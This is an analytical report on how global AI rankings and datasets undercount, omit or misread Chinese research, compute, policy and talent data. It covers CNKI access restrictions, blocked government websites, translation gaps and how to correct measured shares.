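# What cross-national AI comparisons lose when Chinese data is excluded or unavailable

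## What a cross-national AI comparison counts, and how China goes missing from it

A cross-national AI comparison measures countries on some aspect of artificial intelligence, such as published research, specialised chips in use by companies, private investment, or the government's readiness to use the technology. Some comparisons chart each measure separately, while others combine dozens of measures into one score and rank countries by it. China comes first or second on many individual measures, but its figures are often harder for outsiders to collect than those of other large AI producers. How compilers handle that difficulty can change which country ranks higher.

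### The main publishers and what they count

The best-known comparison is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Much of its data comes from other organisations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its list of notable AI models from the research group Epoch AI, its papers from OpenAlex (a free worldwide catalogue of scholarly work), its patents from a European Patent Office database, and its software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A gap in any of those sources carries over into the report. By these data, China published more AI papers than any other country in 2024 and took 74% of AI patent grants, while American developers released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30. Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) describes a companion web tool that groups indicators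 under broad headings and lets users adjust the comparison. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, counted 42 indicators and 36 countries in the tool's 2023 version.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) specialise in research output. Their Merged Academic Corpus holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, drawn from five databases according to ETO's *Documentation*. Epoch AI catalogues notable models, AI chips and GPU clusters, which are large groups of processors used to train and run AI systems. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the cluster dataset and, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, attributed about 75% of its computing performance to the United States and 15% to China.

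Two British organisations publish overall rankings. The consultancy Oxford Insights produces the Government AI Readiness Index, which estimates how far each government can use AI to benefit the public and scores 195 countries on 69 indicators (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The news company Tortoise produces the Global AI Index, whose 2024 edition covered 83 countries under the headings of implementation, innovation and investment. Security Informed reported that this edition mixed measures of total capacity with measures relative to population and economy. China ranks second in the 2025 edition, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* (2025), but eighth in the Oxford Insights index. The ranks differ partly because the indexes measure different things, and a country can have a large AI industry and a government that makes modest use of it. Iida and colleagues nevertheless think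 their rank for China "likely understates its true capabilities", because the government discloses little about its initiatives and Chinese technology runs largely on its own platforms.

Governments, international organisations, think tanks and the media use these numbers. Iida and colleagues name UNESCO and the G20 among the users of their index. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation presented a climb to 40th place as progress towards technological leadership (*+14 spots in a year*, 2025). The London policy institute Chatham House used Tortoise's 2024 ranks to sort countries and set the United States and China apart as "AI superpowers". Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) observes that media outlets and think tanks in the United States and Europe have cited the AI Index for years. CSET reports that the policy community increasingly uses research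 output to judge technological competition between the United States and China.

Two comparisons can disagree about China because their methods differ, even when no data is missing, and missing data is a further source of disagreement. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) tried three methods of identifying AI papers. Of the papers selected by at least one method, only 19% were selected by all three. By their preferred method, China overtook the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, which made different choices about definitions, country assignment and tied citation counts, had projected that this would happen in 2025.

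### Five ways Chinese data goes missing

Some comparisons exclude China altogether. The OECD.AI Index covers only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China. The AI Index ranking of AI authors and inventors also omits China, because its data supplier tracks talent only outside the country. Readers may not think to look for China in a chart headed "top 15 countries", though those who do will see at once that it is missing.

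An undercount is harder to notice than a complete omission because China still appears in the data. Stanford HAI attributes to China 11% of the AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, which users give to mark their interest. The count omits the domestic sites Gitee and GitCode, where Chinese programmers often share code instead, and HAI calls China's share "likely understated". Epoch AI has made a focused effort to find Chinese models for its catalogue but warns that its coverage of them may be worse, since its staff have more trouble searching Chinese-language documents and websites.

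Some papers count toward the world total but are not assigned to any country. For 2024, 39.3% of the papers in the AI Index have an unknown affiliation, more than twice China's recorded 17.8%. HAI attributes the jump in unknown affiliations mainly to changes in the coverage of metadata, the catalogue details that accompany each paper. These papers lower every country's share, and they lower China's more than others' if Chinese institutions produced a disproportionate number of them. Similarly, 28% of the distinct organisations in ETO's corpus have no country assigned, though that figure does not measure how many papers those organisations produced.

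Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese GPU clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure. It does this to protect its public sources and to reduce the risk that owners remove information, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation*. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000, and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Epoch AI keeps the full records privately, so its own calculations need not be less accurate, but outsiders cannot check a Chinese entry or match it against another dataset.

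Official totals pose a different problem, since they are meant to cover the whole country but nobody outside it can recount them. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, quotes data from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference that put national capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June of that year (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Anyone who uses this figure has to accept the compilers' decisions about which machines to count, and the total could be too high or too low.

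### The arithmetic of an undercount

Coverage, written c, is the fraction of a country's real activity that a dataset records, between 0 and 1. Let C be China's true count and O the count for the rest of the world, and suppose for the moment that the dataset records the rest of the world in full. It then holds cC Chinese items out of cC + O altogether, and China's measured share m is

m = cC / (cC + O)

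Suppose Chinese institutions wrote 40 of the world's 100 papers. If the dataset includes half of those 40 (c = 0.5) and all 60 others, China's share appears as 20/80, or 25%, instead of 40%.

The calculation also runs backwards. Solving for C gives C = mO / (c(1 − m)), and putting this into the true share, C / (C + O), makes O cancel:

true share = m / (m + c(1 − m))

With m = 0.25 and c = 0.5, the corrected share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. The correction needs only the published share and an estimate of coverage, so a reader can apply it without the underlying counts.

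The 15 percentage points that China loses are divided among the other countries, whose shares all rise by the same factor, here 100/80, or 1.25. The table shows this for an imaginary country B, which wrote 30 of the 60 non-Chinese papers.

| Coverage of China | China's measured share (true share 40%) | B's measured share (true share 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
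| 0.50 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| 0 (exclusion) | 0% | 50.0% |

Country B draws level once the dataset misses a quarter of China's papers, and beyond that point it leads, without having written anything more.

A change in coverage looks like a trend. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while Chinese laboratories carry on as before, China's measured share drops from 34.8% to 25%. If coverage improves, the measured share rises in the same misleading way. ETO notes that earlier versions of its corpus covered China-based journals better, before it and many other organisations outside China lost access to them. Methods change too. HAI used to locate GitHub projects by their owners' internet addresses, but many users in China and Hong Kong connect through VPNs, which disguise their location, so projects were assigned to the wrong places. HAI now uses the location those users state in their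 profiles. Differences between old and new editions can therefore reflect changes in method as well as real changes in each country's activity.

Rankings have the same problem. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford Insights index in a single year, but the publisher also adopted a new research question and new indicators that year. Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* that China ranked sixth in the first version of the new edition, but Oxford Insights later corrected errors in the scores.

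Real datasets miss part of every country's activity, so if the source records a fraction d of the rest of the world, the correction should use c/d in place of c. A very incomplete dataset can still give fair shares, provided it misses all countries equally. Pilz and colleagues rely on this when they call their distribution of AI supercomputers "broadly representative", although they estimate that they captured only 10–20% of world performance. The evidence on whether China fits that pattern is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset includes 20–37% of Nvidia's H100 chips but about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, and it describes coverage of Chinese companies as "particularly poor". But it also estimates that the dataset covered 10–20% of total Chinese computing performance between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, about the same as for the world. If that last estimate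 is right, China's 15% share may need little correction.

### Bounds, and the error in the other direction

An analyst rarely knows c exactly, so they should give bounds, the lowest and highest values a figure could take under stated assumptions about the missing data. Suppose China's measured share is 25% and its coverage is between 0.4 and 0.8. The corrected share is then between 29% and 45%. China produces more than a quarter of the total at any coverage in this range, but whether it produces more than a third depends on the exact coverage.

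Counting the papers with no known affiliation gives bounds on China's share without any estimate of coverage. In the 2024 AI Index data, China's share would stay at 17.8% if none of these unassigned papers were Chinese and rise to 57.0% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible. But if every unassigned paper were American, the United States would lead with 46.5%, so the counts alone do not strictly settle which country is ahead. Narrowing the range requires looking up the affiliations in a sample of the unassigned papers.

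Some outside estimates of China's compute include a confidence range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip), with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. That range is 9% to 24% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk cites for the cumulative output of leading chip designers. Reporting only the central estimate, 14%, would hide that the high end is more than two and a half times the low end.

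Adding Chinese databases can correct an undercount, but it can also produce an overcount. In the earlier example of 100 papers, a compiler who adds a Chinese source might recover all 40 Chinese papers but also bring in 20 records that are duplicates or would have failed the test applied to papers from elsewhere. China would then have 60 of 120 records, and its true share of 40% would appear as 50%. Duplicates are a risk because ETO's matching works less well when databases list the same article under titles in different languages.

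A compiler who screens other countries' papers by citations or by journal has to screen any added Chinese papers in the same way. In the corpus that CSET used for 2010–2022, which then still included the Chinese database CNKI, 33% of China's internationally co-authored papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 10% of its other papers. A database of domestic journals probably adds far more papers from the less-cited group. An average set of papers would also score about 10%, so the figures give no reason to dismiss China's purely domestic work.

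### Questions to put to any chart

Does the comparison include China? What source do the Chinese figures come from? What language does that source use to collect and classify its items? What happens to items with no country listed?

It is easy to find out that the AI Index chart of publications includes China, uses data from OpenAlex, covers only English-language papers, and keeps unassigned papers in the total under their own label. Checking which languages a comparison covers can reveal gaps that a list of sources would not. ETO's corpus contains papers in Chinese, but the software that labels papers as AI research runs only on those with an English title or abstract, so a Chinese-language paper without either can be in the corpus but missing from the AI count. The treatment of unassigned papers matters just as much, since removing them from the AI Index data would raise China's reported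 share from 17.8% to 29.2%.

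## Why Chinese data cannot be reached or read

How to fill a gap in the Chinese figures depends on its cause. If a database has closed its foreign accounts, another supplier or a partner in China may hold the same records. If the papers are already in the dataset but lack an English title or abstract, they need translating. If the Chinese government never published a document, researchers in Beijing cannot read it either, and the comparison can only give bounds for the missing figure.

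A few simple checks usually separate these causes.

| What the compiler finds | What to check | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese website does not open | Whether it opens from Hong Kong or the mainland | Blocking of foreign visitors, or a network fault | A connection from inside the region; no score of zero for a page that failed to load |
| A database rejects foreign accounts | Whether it wants a mainland internet address, a Chinese phone number or a new licence | Access rules | Another supplier or a licensed partner |
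| An article is missing from a Chinese database | Whether a second Chinese database has it | Removal, sometimes over copyright | The second database |
| Articles open one at a time, but nobody supplies the full set of records | Whether the owner sells or shares a data feed | No bulk access | A hand-drawn sample, to estimate coverage |
| Chinese-language papers are in the corpus but not in the AI count | The number of papers in each language before and after the AI filter | Translation gap | Translation, or a filter that reads Chinese |
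| No source inside or outside China has the document | Gaps in official serial numbers | Non-disclosure | Bounds |

### The CNKI restriction and its partial reversal

Several of these causes affected CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic literature, at the same time. Tsinghua University founded the service in 1999, and it carries more than 90% of China's academic journals, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study*. About 1,600 institutions outside mainland China used it in 2023.

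China's State Administration for Market Regulation began an antitrust investigation into CNKI in May 2022. On 24 June, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a security review of CNKI under the country's national security, cybersecurity and data security laws (Cao, 2022, *Cybersecurity review on CNKI underway*). The CAC's notice referred to large amounts of personal information and to important data on defence, industry and telecommunications, according to the China Media Project. Semafor adds that the regulator accused CNKI of exposing information about major projects, scientific achievements and "key technological trends". Research on AI could easily fall under that description.

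Foreign universities received notices in March 2023, and on 1 April CNKI suspended their full-text downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to the *Joint statement* (2023) by the Council on East Asian Libraries and three other librarians' groups. The German library service CrossAsia also listed the national census among the suspended databases in *Service Unterbrechungen bei vier CNKI Datenbanken* (2023), but said the main journal database was unaffected. Scholars feared that the restriction would spread to the whole of CNKI, Times Higher Education reported in *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). It did not spread that far, so describing CNKI as closed to foreigners since 2023 overstates the restriction.

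The authorities never explained why they chose these types of content. Kyoto University Library's *Suspension of the use of Chinese Doctoral and Master Dissertation (CDMD)* (2023) attributed the cut to Chinese rules on sending data abroad, in force since September 2022. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, the Wall Street Journal also reported that work by CSET and another Washington think tank, partly on the Chinese military's use of AI, had contributed to Beijing's decision to restrict access to some data. In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI 50 million yuan (US$6.9 million). Deng reported in *China fines academic research database owner CNKI US$6.9 million* that the company had collected users' data without consent. That finding concerned CNKI's treatment of its users, so it does not show which papers the regulator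 considered sensitive.

Access returned in stages. East View, CNKI's distributor for North America and Britain, announced in March 2024 that proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census were available again (*Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, 2024). Theses returned at first in only three of ten subject series, covering the humanities, education and social sciences, and economics. The series on electronics and information science, which would hold most AI theses, reopened in April with the rest. In April, East View still listed the patent database and the Scholarly Citations Database as suspended.

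Full restoration of CNKI access gave each library only what it had subscribed to before. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), from the University of California's shared digital library, describes the thesis database as fully restored, but the university subscribes to only four of the ten series, not including the one on electronics and information science. A researcher there will find few Chinese AI theses because of the university's subscription, rather than any action by the Chinese government.

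Separately, CNKI withdrew some articles from its journal database after the antitrust investigation raised copyright problems. According to the Council on East Asian Libraries, CNKI also deleted the index entries, so users could no longer tell that the articles had existed. CDL reported in 2024 that most journal content remained available but that searches could not find the withdrawn articles. East View was having difficulty tracking the affected journals. A compiler therefore cannot treat a CNKI search as a complete list of what Chinese journals have published, even with a full subscription.

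### Reading access and bulk data

By 2026 foreign readers can again use most of CNKI. *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方*, a guide from Japan's National Diet Library updated on 29 September 2026, notes that anyone can search CNKI for free and that visitors to the library can read and print CNKI journal articles on its terminals. CNKI also markets itself abroad, and in May 2025 it gave a Hungarian medical university a trial of a research assistant that summarises papers from its database (Semmelweis University's *China National Knowledge Infrastructure AI* (2025)). Library notices can be out of date, so it is safer to test a download. For example, an undated page from the University of British Columbia's library still marks CNKI theses and proceedings as suspended (UBC Library).

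Anyone calculating China's share of AI research by counting papers needs a machine-readable record of every paper, with its title, abstract, year, authors and institutions, as well as permission to process the whole set. A library login is not enough, because it lets one person open articles one at a time, and library licences generally forbid mass downloading.

This bulk access has not visibly recovered. ETO blames Chinese policies for the difficulty of obtaining Chinese-language publication data. Its corpus once included CNKI, but it now lists five sources, none of them a Chinese database: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO still reported the loss in documentation with a latest dated change of August 2025, more than a year after libraries regained their theses. CNKI has also told Ex Libris, whose software runs many university library catalogues, that it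 is not currently supplying metadata for those catalogues (Ex Libris' *CNKI*). Ex Libris gives no reason, and CNKI is considering how it could provide the records, so the cause may be commercial or technical rather than a state ban.

The effect is visible in the languages of ETO's corpus. ETO describes Chinese as the most common language of academic publishing after English, but the second most common language for titles in its corpus is Japanese, at 5%. Chinese is the most common non-English language for abstracts, but at only 3%. Anyone compiling a dataset can run this check without access to a Chinese source. If Chinese ranks below a language with far fewer researchers, the dataset is probably missing Chinese journals.

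Reading access can still help estimate how much is missing. Suppose a researcher draws 400 AI papers at random from Chinese journals on CNKI and finds 120 of them in OpenAlex. OpenAlex then covers about 30% of such papers, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That figure applies only to domestic journals. If half of China's AI papers appear in them and OpenAlex covers 90% of the other half, it covers 60% of China's AI papers overall, which is the figure to use in the correction formula. The sample would miss articles that CNKI has withdrawn, so the researcher should draw part of it from another database. The National Diet Library's guide mentions Wanfang, a competitor with more than 8,800 Chinese journals and free searching.

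### Company registers, data-export rules and government websites

Foreign users lost access to several commercial databases at about the same time as the CNKI theses. The China Project reported in 2023 that Qichacha, a register of Chinese companies, had begun to require a Chinese phone number. Tianyancha, a similar service, could be opened only from internet addresses in mainland China, and overseas customers of the financial data provider Wind also reported losing access. In November 2025, the search company Baidu's register, Aiqicha, still displayed a notice refusing visitors from outside the mainland. Analysts use such registers to find out who owns or has invested in a start-up, so these restrictions affect investment figures more than research figures.

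Whether a user can get around a barrier depends on its type. A VPN with a Chinese exit point may get a user into a site that checks only the visitor's internet address. It does not help if the site requires a Chinese phone number, because those numbers are tied to the holder's identity card. Some providers have cancelled foreign licences, which leaves users with no workaround.

Chinese law also affects people who might pass the data on. Since September 2022 the CAC has required a review before companies send large or important sets of data abroad. It relaxed the rules in March 2024, exempting data generated through academic cooperation if it contains no personal information and no "important data", a legal category whose limits are unclear. A 2023 revision extended the anti-espionage law to all documents and data related to national security, without defining that term. Victor Shih, a China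 specialist at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even using publicly available information could count as a violation. A colleague in China who collects restricted records for a compiler may therefore be taking a legal risk.

Government websites matter to indexes that score countries on their AI strategies and public services. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), Vincent Brussee of Leiden University measured how many Chinese government websites can be opened from abroad. In November 2025, Brussee requested all 13,508 official sites listed in China's national register through home internet connections in 14 places, allowing each site three attempts of up to 15 seconds. Shanghai served as the baseline, to separate sites that block access from abroad from sites that were broken.

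| Connection | Share of government sites that opened |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa (best result elsewhere) | 49.7% |
| Netherlands (lowest result) | 46.7% |

Deliberate blocking accounts for a minority of the failures. From the United States, 8.3% of sites explicitly refused the visitor or hid their address from foreign name servers, the directories browsers use to find a site. Brussee puts the true figure at up to 10.5%, since some sites that timed out would probably have refused the request if it had reached them. Another 38–40% of requests from outside the mainland timed out. Brussee traced one request that timed out, sent from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It entered China quickly, then passed back and forth between data centres in several cities without reaching the server.

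Brussee attributes most time-outs to weak infrastructure. They cluster among the websites of city-level governments far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A policy of concealment would more likely target politically sensitive regions, but Xinjiang and Tibet have few time-outs. Officials also have little reason to fix the problem, because central inspectors test loading speeds only from inside China. However, Brussee could not rule out that the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system, also slows connections by inspecting cross-border traffic.

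*The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, an earlier study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that 74% of 517 government sites opened from its test locations. Brussee later found that fewer than half did, but the two results cannot establish a trend because MERICS tested the most visited government sites, while Brussee tested all of them, including thousands of small local ones.

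Someone scoring a government should not count a policy as missing because a web page fails to load. The government website of Anhui, the province where the speech-recognition company iFlytek is based, has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022. An assessor in London will therefore not find Anhui's AI plans there, even if they are visible from Shanghai. Trying again from Hong Kong is an easy first step, since about a third of the sites that block the rest of the world allow visitors from Hong Kong.

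Some Chinese policy documents are not public anywhere. The documents carry serial numbers, so MERICS could look for gaps in the sequence. It found that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022. Disclosure of documents on science and innovation began to decline after 2017, and the science ministry kept its five-year plan for innovation secret. Other documents disappear after publication. Of 3,863 links to official sources from 2021, 78% still worked two years later. Most of the others failed because websites were inaccessible or had been redesigned, but about 2% of the links failed because the specific document had been removed. A compiler can guard against dead links by saving a copy of every page used.

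### Gaps that arise outside China

Western companies and data compilers cause some of the gaps. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* describes losing access as the company cracked down on VPN users. The contributor now uses Western models through relay stations, resellers that pass on requests from accounts elsewhere. This is one person's report, so it does not show how common the practice is. But if a supplier counts users by account or internet address, it will record this use in the wrong country or fail to recognise it as Chinese. No Chinese agency could correct the figure, because only the Western supplier has the record.

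App store data also leaves out many Chinese apps. Of 58 Chinese apps with more than 100 million monthly users, MERICS found only 17 in both the German Apple and Google stores. Google's store does not operate in China, so many Chinese developers never make a version for it. A ranking of AI apps by downloads from the two stores would miss much of the Chinese market even if every company disclosed its figures.

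Publishers may also hold Chinese data but release it only with the details obscured, as Epoch AI does in its GPU cluster data. In that case, it makes sense to ask the publisher for the totals, or for a check against its private records, before searching Chinese sources again.

### From a Chinese paper to a line in the count

Chinese papers that reach a Western database still go through software that works best in English. ETO documents its process in enough detail to show how it handles a Chinese paper.

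A paper first needs a subject label. ETO trained its AI classifier on titles and abstracts from arXiv, a preprint site where authors and editors tag papers by field. The classifier accepts only English text, but a paper written in Chinese can pass if its journal prints an English title and abstract, as many Chinese journals do, and the supplier includes them. Papers that pass may still give the classifier only a title, since 68% of the corpus has an English title but only 41% has an English abstract.

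For papers on large language models and chip design, ETO instead uses a general-purpose language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to summarise each paper and then classify the summary. Models of this kind can read Chinese, but ETO gives this one only papers that have an English title or abstract.

Next, the software converts each author's stated affiliation into a standard name and looks up the country in ROR, a public register of research organisations. If the organisation is not in ROR, ETO uses its own model to try to identify the country, and if that fails, the country field stays empty. One institution may use several English names. Beihang University, for example, is also called Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Two institutions may also share a name, as the separate China Universities of Geosciences in Wuhan and Beijing do. Confusing those two distorts a ranking of universities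 but doesn't change China's total, because both are in China. China's total falls when the country field is empty for a Chinese institution.

Spelling Chinese names in Latin letters also makes it harder to identify authors. The names 张伟 and 章威 share no characters, yet both become Zhang Wei, so software may merge two people into one. It may also split one person into two when some papers give a full name and others only an initial. ETO warns of this second error, which makes an author appear to have written less than they did. These errors matter most to comparisons that count researchers.

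Finally, the software looks for duplicates. ETO treats two records as the same paper if they agree on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). One of the four is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. A third test matches records from the same year with nearly identical wording. If one supplier lists a paper in Chinese and another lists its English version, the titles and abstracts differ, and the surname 王 does not match Wang. Both records remain unless they share a DOI or a list of references.

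These errors partly offset each other at present. The Chinese duplicate has no English text, so the classifier never labels it and it does not inflate the AI count. If ETO translated every Chinese record and changed nothing else, the duplicate would enter the count as a second paper. Matching exact titles would not catch it, because a machine translation of a Chinese title will rarely repeat the authors' English wording. A compiler who adds translation therefore also needs looser matching, such as comparing meaning and author lists together, and should check a sample of the matches by hand.

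### What machine translation has changed by 2026

ETO has translated all the names of funding organisations in its corpus but only part of the other fields, and calls translating every title and abstract "cost-prohibitive". A rough calculation suggests that this is no longer true of machine translation itself. ETO's 280 million articles include about 84 million foreign-language titles and 25 million foreign-language abstracts. If reading and writing takes 60 tokens (words or fragments of words) per title and 600 per abstract, the total is about 20 billion tokens. That would cost around $20,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, or $200,000 at ten times that price. The Chinese records alone would cost far less. Staff time for checking would be extra, and commercial suppliers may restrict which outside services can process their text.

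ChinaXiv Translations already translates a whole Chinese preprint repository, ChinaXiv, into English. According to its *Help & FAQ*, the service collects new papers every night and translates them with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It leaves formulas unchanged and advises readers to check important information against the original. The service depends on ChinaXiv being open, and the same software could not translate the CNKI records that ETO no longer receives.

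Imperfect translation is a smaller obstacle to counting papers than to reading them. In February 2026 arXiv began to require full English text and allowed authors to use AI for the translation, according to Slashdot's summary of a Nature report. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, nevertheless called AI translation "good but not good enough". The same summary cites a 2025 test of translation between Chinese and English in which GPT-5-high scored nearly 77, against a human expert benchmark of 80. A clumsy sentence can mislead someone who relies on a paper's argument, but a classifier only has to identify the paper's topic, which most clumsy sentences leave clear. Researchers compiling a comparison could also skip translation and have a language model label the Chinese text directly, after testing it on a few hundred papers labelled by Chinese-speaking researchers.

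Machine translation has made Chinese text much easier to use once a compiler has it, but it does not help with journals that never reach the dataset. The small share of Chinese titles and abstracts in ETO's corpus suggests that these missing journals are the larger part of the problem.

### What translation projects select and miss

English-speaking analysts also rely on people who choose and translate Chinese documents. CSET translates policy papers, technical standards and other material on technology and security. DigiChina, based at Stanford University, focuses on digital law and regulation. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI publishes translations of Chinese articles and essays about AI, including commentary on companies and public debates. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, summarises Chinese safety research and policy in English.

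A translator's choice of which texts to translate can be very useful to someone who needs to understand a rule. In *Translation* (2022), Creemers and Webster published the CAC's revised measures for cybersecurity reviews in English within two weeks of the Chinese text. Their introduction explains that the review system became known abroad through the case of the ride-hailing company Didi. They built on earlier translations by DigiChina, which had already compared the 2020 version with a draft of the revision. Readers can therefore follow how the law changed from one version to the next, which they could not do with an automatic translation of the final text alone.

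Translators choose documents that seem important or revealing, so translated collections are not a representative sample of Chinese writing on AI. Routine technical papers, local government notices and failed projects attract less attention than a national plan. If a project publishes twice as many translations about AI safety as it did the year before, Chinese authors may have written more on the subject, or the translators may have become more interested in it. Researchers cannot use such a collection to calculate what share of Chinese AI writing covers a topic, because it does not record the documents the translators passed over.

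Reliance on a few selected texts can also make China look stronger than it is. Tessa Baker of CSET told The China Project that losing access to Chinese data might lead people to exaggerate the country's technical advances based on hearsay and anecdotes. MERICS expects a narrower set of sources to encourage extreme predictions of either China's collapse or its dominance.

Selecting whole journals avoids part of this problem. According to the National Diet Library, the Japan Science and Technology Agency provides Japanese-language records, many with abstracts, of about 2.29 million articles from some 770 Chinese journals in science, technology and medicine. Wanfang carries more than ten times as many journals, and users can search the agency's records only in Japanese. But with a list of the journals, a compiler can identify the missing ones and estimate how much AI research those contain.

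## Comparing AI researchers and talent flows

The talent figures in the AI Index leave out Chinese researchers by design, so translation cannot fill the gap. The 2026 edition lists among its main findings that the United States is "home to more AI talent than any other country", but the figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks scientists and engineers outside China.

### How India came to rank second in the world

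Zeki looks for people with a record of contributing to AI research, data repositories or new models. Stanford HAI gives the total as 658,000 and charts the 21 countries that the AI Index data covers. The largest are:

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 |
| India | 50,460 |
| Germany | 48,520 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 |
| Canada | 31,450 |
| France | 18,820 |
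| China | not covered |

Stanford HAI states in the text beside the chart and in the appendix that Zeki works "outside of China". It omits this limit from the claim about the United States in the highlights at the front of the chapter and in its web summary, *Research and Development* (2026), which many readers will see instead of the chapter.

Stanford HAI's report, released on 13 April 2026, ranked India second among the authors and inventors identified by Zeki, which tracks people outside China. Within days, Indian media had dropped the qualification. Mudgal (2026), in *India ranks 2nd globally for top AI authors & inventors in 2025*, gave India the "world's second-largest pool", and ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) followed two days later. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the three largest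 counts. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) mentioned the exclusion of China in brackets, but still described India as "second in the world" in the same sentence.

A year earlier, Zeki Data's own publicity, *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), also made forecasts about talent "around the world" without mentioning that China was missing. Tech.co's news article on the study, *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), did mention it, describing data on about 800,000 people in 115 countries, "with the notable exception of China".

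A Chinese headcount would also have to use Zeki's definition to be comparable with Zeki's figures, but that definition is not stable. Zeki Research (2024) counted 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers in February 2024, less than a fifth of the number it used 14 months later.

Zeki excludes people based on where they live, not where they come from. A Tsinghua graduate who works for Google in California is counted among the 220,520 people in the American total, but if she takes a job in Beijing, she would presumably drop out of the data. The exclusion therefore affects figures on movement between countries as well as the ranking.

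### What the 89% fall measures

The report also highlights that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported the fall alongside comparisons of American and Chinese models, patents and investment. The data may not record Chinese researchers' moves at all, though a reader could easily take the fall as evidence about them.

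It is also unclear whether the 89% describes arrivals or net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The wording suggests arrivals, but Stanford HAI illustrates the figure online with a chart of net flow. The two measures can change by very different percentages. If 1,000 people arrive in a year and 700 leave, the net gain is 300. If arrivals then drop to 800 and departures stay the same, arrivals fall by 20% but the net gain falls by 67%, to 100.

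The net flows are small. Stanford HAI reports a net inflow to the United States of 324.6 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, as a 12-month rolling average. The published values for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth, which is consistent with averages of twelve monthly headcounts. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people over the 12 months at the peak and 312 in the latest 12 months, or 0.14% of its total. India's net outflow of 16.9, the largest in the dataset and the basis for headlines about a brain drain, would be about 200 people out of 50,460.

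Late profile updates probably exaggerate the most recent part of the decline. When someone's career history stops, Zeki carries the last known country forward, so a researcher who moved in 2025 but has not updated their profile still appears in the old country. Zeki smooths the series to reduce the effect of delays, but smoothing cannot add unrecorded moves. Stanford HAI finds that both inflows and outflows have slowed recently, which could reflect a real loss of mobility, missing updates, or both. Delays are unlikely to explain the whole American decline, since Zeki's 2025 study dated its start to late 2022.

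According to the appendix, Zeki assigns people to countries based on their career histories, but the appendix gives no rule for moves to or from China. If a researcher moves from Beijing to Seattle, Zeki might record an arrival because the career history lists the Beijing job, or it might add a new American resident without recording a move. A researcher who goes the other way might count as a departure, disappear from the data, or still be listed in the United States because the old profile was never updated.

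If Zeki leaves out arrivals from China, their effect depends on how many there were in 2017 and how that number has changed since. Let s be China's share of all arrivals in 2017, and r the number of Chinese arrivals in 2025 divided by the number in 2017. Arrivals from elsewhere fell to 11% of their earlier level, so

true fall = 1 − [(1 − s) × 0.11 + s × r]

A conference sample gives a rough value for s. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 31% of the sampled researchers working at US institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. Chinese graduates therefore made up about 39% of those whose first degree came from outside the United States. With s = 0.39, the true fall would be 54% if Chinese arrivals had held steady, 74% if they had halved and 93% if they had stopped. Chinese arrivals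 would need to have more than doubled to cancel the fall. Including China would therefore probably still show a fall, but it may not be 89%.

### Who counts as a country's researcher

Zeki combines several kinds of record. Other comparisons rely mainly on one, and each kind misses different people in China.

| Source of names | Whom it finds | Whom it tends to miss in China | What "country" usually means |
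|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading conferences | Authors of selective machine-learning research | Engineers who do not publish; authors who use domestic journals | Workplace, or place of first degree |
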